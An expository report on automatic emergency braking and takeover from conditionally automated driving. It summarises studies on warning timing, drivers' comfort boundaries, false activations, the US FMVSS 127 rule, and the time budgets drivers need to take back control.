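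At 60 km/h, eight of the nine drivers never crashed. At 80 km/h, some always crashed and others sometimes escaped. At 100 km/h, everyone crashed, after losing 40 to 60% of their speed. The drivers were in their twenties and knew that something would appear, so ordinary drivers would probably do worse.

At the closing speed in the Regulation 152 tests, a car that starts full braking at the last possible moment has to warn the driver about 1.5 seconds before impact. A driver who reacts in 0.6 seconds starts braking 0.9 seconds before impact and can stop without help, but the driver in the earlier worked example, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, reaches the brake only at the moment of impact.

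If the automatic brakes then fail, the first driver has had enough time since the warning to take corrective action, but the second has had none. Even a quick driver can waste the 0.8 seconds by waiting to see whether the car will brake, so the time helps only drivers who brake as soon as they are warned.

When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, the regulation allows the warning to come as late as the start of emergency braking, so the driver may have no time to act between the two.

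### Whether drivers came to rely on the brakes too much

In December 2019 the ministry published *「衝突被害軽減ブレーキがあれば、安心」ではありません。*, a notice telling drivers that automatic braking does not make them safe. The ministry counted 72 cases in 2017 in which a driver had apparently crashed because they expected the car to brake, 101 in 2018 and 80 in the first nine months of 2019.

These figures cannot show how common overreliance was. The ministry compiled them from reports by manufacturers, owners and other agencies, so they omit unreported cases and may include drivers who blamed the system to excuse their own mistakes. The number of cars with automatic braking was also growing quickly. At the 2019 pace, the year's total would have reached about 107, roughly 50% more than in 2017. If the number of equipped cars grew by more than that, the rate per car fell.

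Some owners misunderstood what they had bought. The National Consumer Affairs Center of Japan's *先進安全自動車に関する消費者の使用実態* (2018) reports on a survey of 2,000 owners of cars with driver assistance. Asked whether they understood that such systems are not full automation and must not be trusted too much, 17% said no. More owners had bought the equipment to prevent accidents (896) than to reduce the harm from them (659), although under the original guideline it was meant only to reduce harm. One man who complained to the centre had run into the car in front without knowing that the brakes might not act.

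The name "automatic brake" may be partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In the Automobile Fair Trade Council's *運転支援・自動運転機能の表示等に関する調査結果報告書* (2019), a survey of 600 consumers, about 40% took the term to mean that the car brakes and stops by itself, down from about half in the previous survey. The council's notice *自動ブレーキの作動を自分でテストすることは危険です!!* (2017) describes an owner who tested the brakes at home by driving at a pile of cardboard boxes. The car did not brake, and the boxes scratched it.

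A driver who wrongly believes that the car will stop by itself may still brake every time out of habit, so the misunderstanding alone does not prove overreliance. To show overreliance, researchers would have to record whether drivers follow more closely, look away more often or brake later after buying such a car.

Crash records alone cannot show how much of the benefit of automatic braking is lost to overreliance. The consumer centre accepts that cars with automatic braking have fewer accidents, and Usui and colleagues compared accident data for Subarus with and without the system. A fall in crashes means that overreliance has not cancelled out the benefit, but some of the benefit may still have been lost. In an invented example, suppose the brakes can prevent 60% of rear-end crashes, but the records show a fall of only 50%. Drivers would then be getting into dangerous situations 25% more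 often than before. Calculating that increase requires the 60% figure, which crash records do not contain.

### The Tsukuba experiment on drivers' adaptation

*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021), a University of Tsukuba study, examined how drivers' behaviour changes over a month. The system it tested steered but did not brake. Forty-two people drove a simulator at 80 km/h and repeatedly overtook slower cars, sometimes when another vehicle was dangerously close in the next lane.

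If the driver could see the other vehicle at the edge of the view ahead, the system stiffened the steering wheel and sounded an alarm, but the driver could push through the resistance. If the other vehicle was in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and steered away by itself. The driver could not override this, and an alarm sounded three seconds before the driver regained control.

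Collisions fell significantly as soon as people drove with the system. Their trust, understanding and driving then improved further with practice and training. This is the opposite of the decline the Japanese ministry feared, but the participants had instruction and met many more emergencies than a car owner does. In earlier work, Muslim and Itoh saw many collisions in which drivers misunderstood what the system was doing and steered against it.

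The experiment does not show whether drivers should be able to override an intervention. The system chose its method according to the danger, so a difference in results between the two methods could come from the situations. A fair comparison would test both methods in the same lane change and include false alarms, since that is when an override would help.

Most owners of automatic brakes also lack practice with them. In the consumer centre's survey, 55% of the 1,290 people whose cars had the brakes said they had never experienced or never used the function.

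## How early drivers accept a warning or automatic braking

Drivers who brake as late as they dare still start well before the last point at which they could avoid a collision. General Motors and Ford measured this on test tracks in a joint programme with the US government to find out when a collision warning should sound.

In the tests described in *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project* (Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues, 2003), drivers approached a full-size model of the rear half of a car, mounted on a soft trailer that could take a hit at up to 10 mph. A test driver in the passenger seat had a second brake pedal. The drivers had to hold their speed and then brake or change lanes at the last second. In some runs they braked or steered as they normally would, and in others they braked hard or steered at the last second they "possibly could". Two studies, with 108 and 72 drivers aged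 20 to 71, produced 3,536 braking trials and 790 steering trials.

In *Analysis of Braking and Steering Performance in Car-Following Scenarios*, Smith, Najm and Lam (2003) fitted curves to the median distances at which drivers acted. When the car ahead is stopped, dividing those distances by the moving car's speed gives the time to collision. The bottom row shows the physical limit for a car that can brake at 8 m/s².

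| | 13 m/s | 20 m/s | 27 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal braking | 4.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.4 s |
| Normal lane change | 4.4 s | 4.3 s | 4.3 s |
| Hard braking | 2.8 s | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| Last possible lane change | 2.8 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Physical braking limit | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |

At 20 m/s, drivers who were braking hard "at the last second" began about 2.2 seconds before the physical limit. They needed a deceleration of only about 0.3 g to stop, less than half of what the brakes could deliver. A system that waits until the last point at which a collision can be avoided therefore acts much later than most drivers would.

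At higher speeds, drivers began braking hard with more time left before a collision, but the time left when they began to steer hardly changed, as the formulas for the two physical limits would suggest. When approaching a stopped car at 60 mph, 35 of 36 drivers began hard braking earlier than the last possible lane change, compared with only 21 of 36 at 30 mph.

Drivers braked earlier for a slow car than for a stopped one at the same closing speed. At 13 m/s, they began braking hard at a time to collision of 3.5 seconds for the slow car and 2.8 seconds for the stopped one, perhaps because they wanted to settle at a comfortable distance behind the moving car. A warning at a fixed time to collision cannot suit all these cases. Smith and colleagues show that a 3.5-second warning behind a slower car comes too late for drivers closing at less than 5 m/s and too early for those closing faster.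 The mismatch is modest, though, since their curve puts hard braking at 4.1 seconds for drivers closing at 3 m/s and 3.3 seconds for those closing at 10 m/s.

In more than half of American rear-end crashes, the car ahead was slowing down. Najm and Smith (2004), in *Modeling Driver Response to Lead Vehicle Decelerating*, found that drivers in this situation did not really wait until the last second to brake. Their braking distance depended mostly on their following distance, and some may have just reacted to the brake lights. Najm and Smith therefore set their boundary for hard braking closer to the car ahead, so that 77% of the trials lay outside it. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the boundary is about 35 metres, or 3.5 seconds, from the car ahead.

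They also estimated the boundary inside which braking comes too late, using a simulator study in which researchers distracted the drivers. The boundary is a distance of 0.18 × (closing speed)², which is 18 metres, or 1.8 seconds, at 10 m/s. Drivers began braking inside this distance in 31 of the 34 crashes, and outside it in 26 of the 30 cases where they avoided a crash. Between the two boundaries, a system would have a little under two seconds to act without pre-empting most attentive drivers. This gap is approximate because the boundaries come from different experiments.

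### A model for timing the warning

Kiefer and colleagues turned the braking trials into a formula for the probability p that a driver is in a hard-braking situation. For a stopped car ahead, it is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = −9.073 + 24.225/T + 0.0534 × V

where T is the time to collision in seconds and V the driver's speed in mph. The designer chooses a value of p at which braking should start. With p = 0.75, which Kiefer and colleagues favour, braking should start 2.8 seconds before impact at 30 mph and 3.5 seconds before it at 60 mph. Other coefficients apply when the car ahead is moving steadily or braking, so the sensors have to recognise which of these it is doing but need not measure its deceleration accurately.

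This boundary is close to the upper limit of normal braking. Across the trials, a typical driver began braking hard when the deceleration needed was about the level that only 5% of drivers exceeded when braking normally. The model's braking point came before the driver's normal braking in 4.4% of trials.

A warning has to come before the model's braking point because the driver needs time to react. If the driver and the equipment together take 1.6 seconds to respond, a delay that Kiefer and colleagues use as an example, the warning at 60 mph must sound 5.1 seconds before impact. A distracted driver may need all of that time, but an attentive driver who plans to change lanes at 4.3 seconds will find the same warning a nuisance. Even without the added delay, 15.7% of normal last-second lane changes began after the model's braking point.

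An automatic brake does not need to allow time for a driver to react, so it can activate more than a second later than a warning and still start braking when an attentive driver would. This faster response is one reason for late intervention, but that reason does not require waiting until the physical limit.

### Comfort boundaries for pedestrians

Lübbe and Rosén (2014), in *Pedestrian crossing situations*, looked for drivers' comfort boundary, the point at which they stop feeling comfortable and act, when a pedestrian crosses the road. They had 62 volunteers drive through a junction on a test track at 30 and 50 km/h while a dummy moved out from behind an obstruction. The drivers began to brake between 4.3 and 2.1 seconds before they would have hit the dummy, with a median of 3.2 seconds, and the car's speed made no difference to this timing.

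Lübbe and Rosén suggest that a system could step in 2.5 seconds before a collision, when 90% of drivers have already braked. At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can still avoid the collision until about 0.9 seconds before it. The system would therefore act 1.6 seconds before the last moment when braking could work, but still later than nearly every attentive driver. In the F-16 tests, by contrast, pilots were comfortable until about 1.5 seconds before the recovery would stop working, which left the designers less time to work with.

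In a driving simulator, the corresponding times were 2.6 seconds for a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s and 2.2 seconds for one moving at 2 m/s. The faster pedestrian is farther from the car's path at any given time to collision, which may be why drivers waited longer. *Integrated pedestrian safety assessment methodology* (Lübbe, 2014) proposes using these times in tests for unwanted activations. The tests would penalize a car for braking while most drivers would still be comfortable.

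Such a test would close a loophole in safety ratings. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, has tested automatic braking for crossing pedestrians since 2016. A car that brakes very early can avoid every test dummy, but its rating overstates the benefit if irritated owners switch the system off.

Dozza, Boda and colleagues (2020), in *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?*, worked out the earliest moment at which they consider automatic braking acceptable in four Euro NCAP pedestrian tests. They first varied seven features of a crossing in a simulator, including car speed, pedestrian size and lane width, and analysed 3,171 runs by 88 drivers. They then fitted a model that predicts when drivers begin to brake, and entered the conditions of each test into it to calculate the limit for that test.

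The side the pedestrian came from had the most effect on when drivers braked. According to the fitted model, drivers braked on average about 2.8 seconds before a potential collision with a pedestrian from the near side and 4.5 seconds before one with a pedestrian from the far side. Visibility probably explains much of the difference, because drivers could see the far-side pedestrian for eight seconds and the near-side one for only four. Dozza and colleagues conclude that systems could act earlier for pedestrians from the far side, which no system did at the time.

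An earlier proposal for Euro NCAP did not take the driver into account. It set the earliest time for braking as the moment when the pedestrian could no longer stop a metre short of the car's path. At 60 km/h, the limits from the Chalmers model allow earlier braking than this.

These limits may be too generous. A driver who sees a pedestrian far ahead may ease off and brake lightly at 4.5 seconds, but might not want an emergency stop then. The limits are also based on the average driver, while Lübbe and Rosén's rule delays intervention until 90% of drivers would have braked. The participants met a pedestrian in every one of their 39 runs and sometimes reacted before the pedestrian was visible, so they were probably quicker than ordinary drivers.

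Even a well-measured comfort boundary describes only what drivers usually do. Bärgman et al. (2015) note that drivers sometimes cross theirs voluntarily and return as soon as they safely can. A driver who deliberately squeezes past an obstacle may object to automatic braking that nearly everyone else would accept.

### Whether drivers accept earlier warnings less

A European experiment tested this assumption directly. Participants drove a real car on a test track while watching a simulated road. Cruise control held the car at 50 km/h, and a cyclist became visible four seconds before reaching the car's path. One group heard a warning with 2.6 seconds left, when drivers would still be within their comfort boundary. The other heard it with 1.7 seconds left, when nearly all drivers would normally have braked. The researchers could use data from 31 of the 39 participants, 20 in the early group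 and 11 in the late group.

The results hardly support the researchers' conclusion that drivers preferred the later warning. The median rating of the timing was "just right" in the early group and "too late" in the late group, and this was the only survey question on which the groups differed significantly. Both groups found the warning helpful, necessary and not disturbing, and they were similarly willing to buy the system. Participants who braked sooner after the warning were somewhat more willing to buy it, but this link narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

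The instructions also made the late warning unpleasant by forbidding participants to brake until they heard it. The early group waited 1.32 seconds after the warning on average and the late group 0.65, so they began braking about 1.3 and 1.05 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, both times are close to the physical limit of 0.9 seconds. The longer wait in the early group suggests that drivers did not yet see an emergency at 2.6 seconds, but it doesn't show that the warning annoyed them. Dozza and colleagues even cite this experiment as evidence that drivers are less accepting of warnings outside the comfort boundary.

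Other research gives no simple rule either. Large and colleagues (2018) found that drivers accepted a warning about a crossing pedestrian more readily at five seconds than at two. Jamson and colleagues (2008) found that aggressive drivers preferred warnings adapted to their driving style.

An early warning is useful to a driver who has not seen the hazard, but not to one who has seen it and is about to act. Most experiments use attentive drivers who know what is coming, so their results probably overstate how much early warnings annoy people. A better test would give the same early and late warnings to attentive and distracted drivers and ask both groups to rate them.

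### Disliked alarms and acceptance of the whole system

About half of the alarms from conventional collision warning systems in everyday driving are unnecessary, according to research reviewed in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Würzburg. The system works as designed in these cases, but the driver reacts little or not at all.

Kaß ran four simulator studies to find out why. A warning system extrapolates speeds and distances, whereas drivers also consider what they intend to do and what they think others intend. If the car ahead is slowing to turn off, for instance, a driver may expect the lane to clear in time, but the system predicts a collision. Whether drivers felt they had needed help depended on how dangerous they thought the situation had been.

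In simulator sessions, drivers accepted unnecessary alarms less than useful ones, but the unnecessary alarms did not lower their acceptance of the system as a whole. Kaß considers the effects of such alarms not very serious. The finding weakens the argument that every unnecessary activation pushes drivers towards switching the system off. However, drivers who hear such alarms on their commute every day for a year may be less tolerant.

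The drivers also reacted less strongly as unnecessary alarms accumulated. Weaker reactions prevent needless braking, but they could be dangerous if drivers also become slower to react to a genuine alarm.

How readily a system brakes can affect drivers' vigilance as well as their acceptance. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 48 people drove automated cars through a simulated suburb with emergency braking that missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked for hazards that did not exist. Drivers with the less sensitive brakes were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. More automation made drivers perform worse, however sensitive the brakes were.

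In the experiment, drivers watched the road more carefully when they could not count on the car, which supports intervening sparingly for a reason unrelated to annoyance. The experiment does not show that missing hazards makes driving safer overall, because the misses can cause crashes. The drivers also had to monitor the car for failures, although the experiment called the cars Level 3, and the standard definition of that level does not require constant monitoring.

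### Why needless braking does more harm

Unlike a needless warning, needless braking can by itself cause a rear-end crash. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) also mentions that it can cause discomfort and a loss of trust.

The harm done by needless braking depends on how long the braking lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one second apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

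- If the false braking lasts one second, the front car slows to 12 m/s. The cars end up 8 metres apart.
- If it lasts two seconds, the front car slows to 4 m/s, and the car behind hits it at a speed difference of 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

An attentive driver can ignore a false warning, but when a car brakes fully by mistake, the driver behind has to react to a car that has lost most of its speed. Drivers may therefore tolerate warnings four or five seconds before a predicted collision and rightly object to full braking that early.

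### Unneeded braking on the road

Betschinske and Peters show that unneeded braking is hard to count. Engineers use three definitions of a necessary intervention: the driver expected it, the situation was objectively dangerous, or a collision would have happened without it. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the braking may be necessary under the first two definitions but not under the third. Human reviewers of test recordings may also wrongly mark braking as correct if the car brakes for a "ghost object" in a situation that looks dangerous for some other reason.

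To test a more consistent method, they ran a simplified braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system braked partially when the time to collision fell below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds, thresholds based on a commercial system from 2009. After removing incomplete recordings, they had 250 interventions to evaluate.

| Place | Distance driven by cars | Interventions evaluated |
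|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 |

At intersections, the system would have intervened about once every 3.6 km. Cars on sale brake automatically far less often, and they have more sophisticated checks than this simplified system. The comparison still shows that a threshold late enough for motorways can be much too early for junctions, where road users constantly cross each other's paths.

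Betschinske and Peters propose judging each intervention afterwards, by taking the path the other road user actually followed and calculating whether the car would have hit them if it had not slowed down. They count doubtful cases as unnecessary interventions so that a dangerous false activation is not classified as correct.

Japan's transport ministry published a video about unneeded automatic braking in April 2025 to help drivers stay calm when it happens. In the accompanying notice, the ministry calls such cases rare and says they occur when particular surroundings and conditions coincide. It also cites data in which automatic braking reduced rear-end and similar crashes by about 60%. The ministry gives no rate for unneeded braking, so readers cannot use the notice to compare the harm with the benefit.

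In February 2022, the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of automatic braking with nothing in the way, or about one complaint for every 6,100 cars. The true rate of unnecessary braking could be much higher, since many owners never complain, although some complaints may describe braking that was justified. NHTSA widened the investigation to about three million vehicles in 2024. It also opened an investigation in 2022 into about 416,000 Teslas, after 354 complaints of sudden braking while driver assistance was switched on.

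### The American rule and the objection that it makes cars brake too early

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. As issued, the rule gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The rule also includes two tests in which the car must not brake sharply, one where it drives over a steel plate in the road and one where it passes between two parked cars.

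To stop from 62 mph at 8 m/s², a car must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. In the earlier worked example, the driver could still steer clear until 0.72 seconds before impact. The standard therefore requires the car to start braking while the driver can still avoid the crash.

The carmakers' trade association objected that cars would brake far sooner than drivers expect and be hit from behind, and it challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The test-track trials partly address this objection. At 27 m/s, the typical driver began hard braking at 4.1 seconds and the last possible lane change at 2.7 seconds, so automatic braking at 1.7 seconds would seldom interrupt someone who was about to act.

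The trials do not resolve the concern about erroneous activations, because two track tests cover very few of the situations that might confuse the car's sensors. At 62 mph, the car has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is still at least 48 metres away, and braking by mistake at that speed can cause a long, violent stop.

### Cancelling a wrong activation

Drivers naturally react to unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, but this may not work. *Automatic Emergency Brake System*, an undated web page from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich on its driving experiments, explains that the car overrides the driver during emergency braking and deactivates the accelerator. One reason is that the braking throws the driver forward and can push a foot resting on the accelerator further down. If the pedal still worked, this could accidentally cancel a genuine emergency stop or make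 the car shoot forward as soon as the brakes released. After a number of trials, the designers required drivers to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would drive on.

UN Regulation 152 requires carmakers to let drivers interrupt automatic braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. The action differs between models, so a driver who has not read the manual is unlikely to find it in time.

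Cancelling can help even if the driver is slow. In the example of the two cars, suppose the driver in front needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the false braking and cancel it. This shortens the two-second braking by only half a second, but it leaves the front car moving at 8 m/s instead of 4. The gap to the car behind shrinks to 2 metres but no further. If the false braking lasts only one second, it ends before the driver can cancel it.

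The Japanese ministry mostly advises people on limiting the consequences. It tells them to wear seat belts, secure the load in trucks and keep the windscreen clean in front of the camera. It also tells drivers to press the brake calmly once the car has stopped, to keep it from rolling away.

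## Experiments on how long drivers need to take over

A driver who has to cancel false emergency braking was already driving when it began, but in conditionally automated driving, the person may have been reading for half an hour when the car signals them to take over. Most of the evidence on how much time to allow for taking over comes from one kind of experiment.

In these experiments, a volunteer does some other task while sitting in a simulator that drives itself. When the simulated car approaches something it cannot handle, it makes a takeover request, usually with a sound. The researchers record how soon the person acts and how well they drive afterwards. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), for example, participants practised for two minutes and then let the simulator drive. In some trials they also did a "2-back" task, comparing each new item with the one two places earlier. A spoken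 prompt or a sound then told them to take over because of a pedestrian or a crash ahead.

The researchers set the time budget by choosing how far from the obstacle the takeover request sounds. At 100 km/h, a budget of 7 seconds requires a distance of 194 metres.

### The stages of a takeover

After a request to take over, the driver looks at the road, takes hold of the wheel, makes a first deliberate input and then brings the car under stable control. Gold and Bengler (2014) timed the first two stages. When drivers had 5 seconds to take over, they looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5. When they had 7 seconds, the times were 0.9 and 1.8.

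Takeover time normally ends at the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses this definition. Researchers typically count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. The review excludes studies that end the measurement when the hands reach the wheel, because that movement is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in every situation, while the time needed to decide what to do varies.

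Some researchers use other definitions. *Steering through Time* (2026) counts the first observable input of any kind, including a press on the accelerator, and others count a button press. Two experiments can therefore produce different takeover times for drivers who behaved identically.

Stable control is the hardest stage to measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and no agreed standard. Some of the indicators conflict. For example, a driver who never comes close to the obstacle appears to have done well, but may have braked hard enough to endanger the car behind.

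### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these means do, because each mean combines a group of people. When nothing was urgent, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

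Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take control when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, when the situation was less urgent, and when the takeover request was only visual or absent. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster. Age had no consistent effect.

The review by Liang and colleagues gives figures for some of these influences:

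- **Traffic:** young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds.
- **Type of request:** drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 when the car added a vibration.
- **Age:** in one experiment, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. In another, age made no significant difference.

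### With more time, drivers act later

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers in a moving-base simulator 5 or 7 seconds to take over from the automation. The drivers were travelling at 120 km/h and busy with another task when the request came. On average, they made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds when given 5 seconds and after 2.89 seconds when given 7.

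Drivers given 7 seconds to take over used 0.79 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left them 1.21 seconds more than drivers given 5 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking fully about 2.1 seconds before the moment of impact to avoid a collision. On average, drivers acted 0.8 seconds before that limit when they had 5 seconds and 2.0 seconds before it when they had 7.

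With the longer time budget, drivers put their hands on the wheel 0.3 seconds later and made their first input 0.8 seconds later. If Gold and Bengler's drivers are comparable, most of the delay came after their hands had reached the wheel. Drivers with more time probably spent the extra time looking around and deciding what to do.

Later experiments mostly found the same pattern, but with a smaller effect. The table shows six experiments from the review, beginning with the 2013 experiment.

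| Speed | Time budgets | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |

In the five later experiments, drivers given the longest time budget instead of the shortest used at most about an eighth of the extra time before acting. A longer budget makes people a little slower to act but leaves them much more time to steer or brake.

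These numbers also show that takeover time depends partly on how urgent the situation seems, so drivers may take longer than they need. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that median takeover times are between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds longer for drivers without time pressure than for drivers under pressure.

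The review links short time budgets to quick but poor takeovers, in which drivers overreact and may crash. Gold and colleagues' participants poorly understood the traffic around them even with 7 seconds, the most common budget in experiments with distracted drivers.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse. A driver who sees no danger may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and go back to reading.

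The evidence that more time helps drivers is much stronger than the evidence that too much time harms them. The review lists 11 experiments and the time budget that the researchers recommended in each. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so those experiments could not have found the point at which more time starts to do harm. In another experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

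The right time budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. This may be partly because the braking limit rises with speed, from 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h to 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h for a car that can brake at 8 m/s².

### Four, eight and twelve seconds without a hazard

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested how drivers use extra time when they see no reason to hurry. Thirty-seven people, aged 25 on average, rode in a simulator at 70 km/h while searching for a shape on a screen or watching for red dots. The car announced that it would stop driving itself in 4, 8 or 12 seconds and showed a countdown. There was no obstacle, and drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

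On average, they pressed it with 1.27, 4.61 and 8.27 seconds left, so they took about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the time available delayed them by only one second. Some people let the countdown run out.

Drivers' takeover times also varied more when they had longer to respond. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 0.8 seconds with the 4-second budget and 2.4 seconds with the 8-second budget. Apparently, some drivers took over at once regardless of the countdown, while others used the time to finish what they were doing.

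Drivers felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the time budget had no significant effect on where they looked, how steadily they steered or how well they kept their speed. Gomaa and colleagues still recommend 12 seconds in complex surroundings because drivers there have more to take in. Their measurements offer little support for this, since drivers had about as much time left in the city as in the country. The experiment was also a weak test of whether 4 seconds is enough, because there was no hazard that required drivers to brake or swerve after pressing the button.

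### The Delft experiment and adaptive time budgets

A fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. An adaptive budget would instead be the takeover time the car predicts for this driver in this situation, plus a "takeover buffer" for the manoeuvre that follows.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, set out to measure how much time drivers should be given to take over. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people rode along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Each experienced nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of a memory task. The car beeped three times when it was 7 seconds from a collision ahead. The driver then had to change lanes, pass the obstacle and return to the right-hand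 lane.

Nobody crashed. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and come closer to a collision, and it made them less satisfied and more worried. A harder memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it did not make them brake or steer significantly more sharply.

Drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left after their first input did best on nearly every measure, and Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of this length is close to ideal. But every driver had the same 7-second budget, so a driver with 5 seconds left was one who had acted after 2. The result could mean that a long buffer helps people, that people who react quickly also drive well, or that easy traffic led to both quick reactions and smooth manoeuvres. Researchers would have to give equally quick drivers different budgets to separate these explanations.

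The participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds, and slower drivers wanted the most. Their preferred budget closely followed the line

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took 2 seconds to take over would therefore want about 7.9 seconds, and one who took 5 would want 10.4. Liang and colleagues used these preferences to derive a rule in which the car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

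The rule's average error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. The fixed budget was easy to improve on because drivers had already said that 7 seconds was too short. A fixed budget of 8.5 seconds might have done as well as the rule, but Liang and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also tested the rule only on paper, so no driver experienced an adaptive budget.

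At its boundary, the rule oddly gives a slower driver less time. A driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The formula for preferred budgets has no such jump.

An adaptive time budget depends on how accurately the car predicts the driver's takeover time. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the data from the 2019 meta-analysis, using 18 variables such as the driver's age, the non-driving task and the type of takeover request. The model predicts the average time for a group in an experiment, but a car would have to predict how long one person will take on a given day. According to the review, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are the most dependable source of data for this, while heart rate and other bodily signals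 are still unproven.

To give the driver 10.3 seconds at 100 km/h, the car must also recognise the obstacle from 286 metres away. Liang and colleagues accept that their method does not suit sudden events, such as another car cutting in, where the automation has to act or ask for help immediately.

### Why the average driver is the wrong basis for a time budget

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take two or three times as long as the average. If the time allowed for a takeover is based on the average, these slower drivers will not have enough.

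The older drivers who were reading show how large this effect can be. Their takeover times had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable way to represent the slow tail. Its two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383

The median takeover time is e^μ, or about 4.0 seconds. The slowest 5% of drivers take more than 7.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% take more than 10.3.

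Suppose these drivers are travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, cannot change lanes and can brake at 8 m/s². To stop in time, they must start full braking at least 1.7 seconds before they would hit it. The table shows how many would start too late.

| Time budget | Drivers who start braking too late |
|---|---|
| 6.1 s (the mean takeover time plus braking) | 41% |
| 7 s | 25% |
| 10 s | 4% |
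| 12 s | 1% |

If drivers were given only the average takeover time, about two in five would not take over in time. Haworth and colleagues wanted cockpit alerts to leave enough time for the slowest 5% of crews. Applying the same standard to drivers would require about 9.5 seconds, close to the ten seconds in the international rule for automated lane keeping.

The calculation probably overstates the number of crashes, because those older drivers faced no urgent danger, and many would have hurried if they had seen an obstacle 7 seconds away. The calculation also assumes that the lognormal curve fits the slowest drivers, about whom small experiments provide very little evidence. Whatever the exact numbers, Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread, so a task that slows the average driver slows the slowest drivers by even more.

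An average response time can also leave out the most important cases, those in which the driver doesn't respond. In a second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues showed 29 drivers visual requests to take over 7 seconds before a collision, either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. When drivers responded, they took an average of 2.59 seconds with the windscreen and 2.78 with the tablet. But they missed 18 of the 232 requests, 15 of them on the tablet. When the researchers counted each miss as 7 seconds, the gap between the displays grew from 0.19 to 0.62 seconds.

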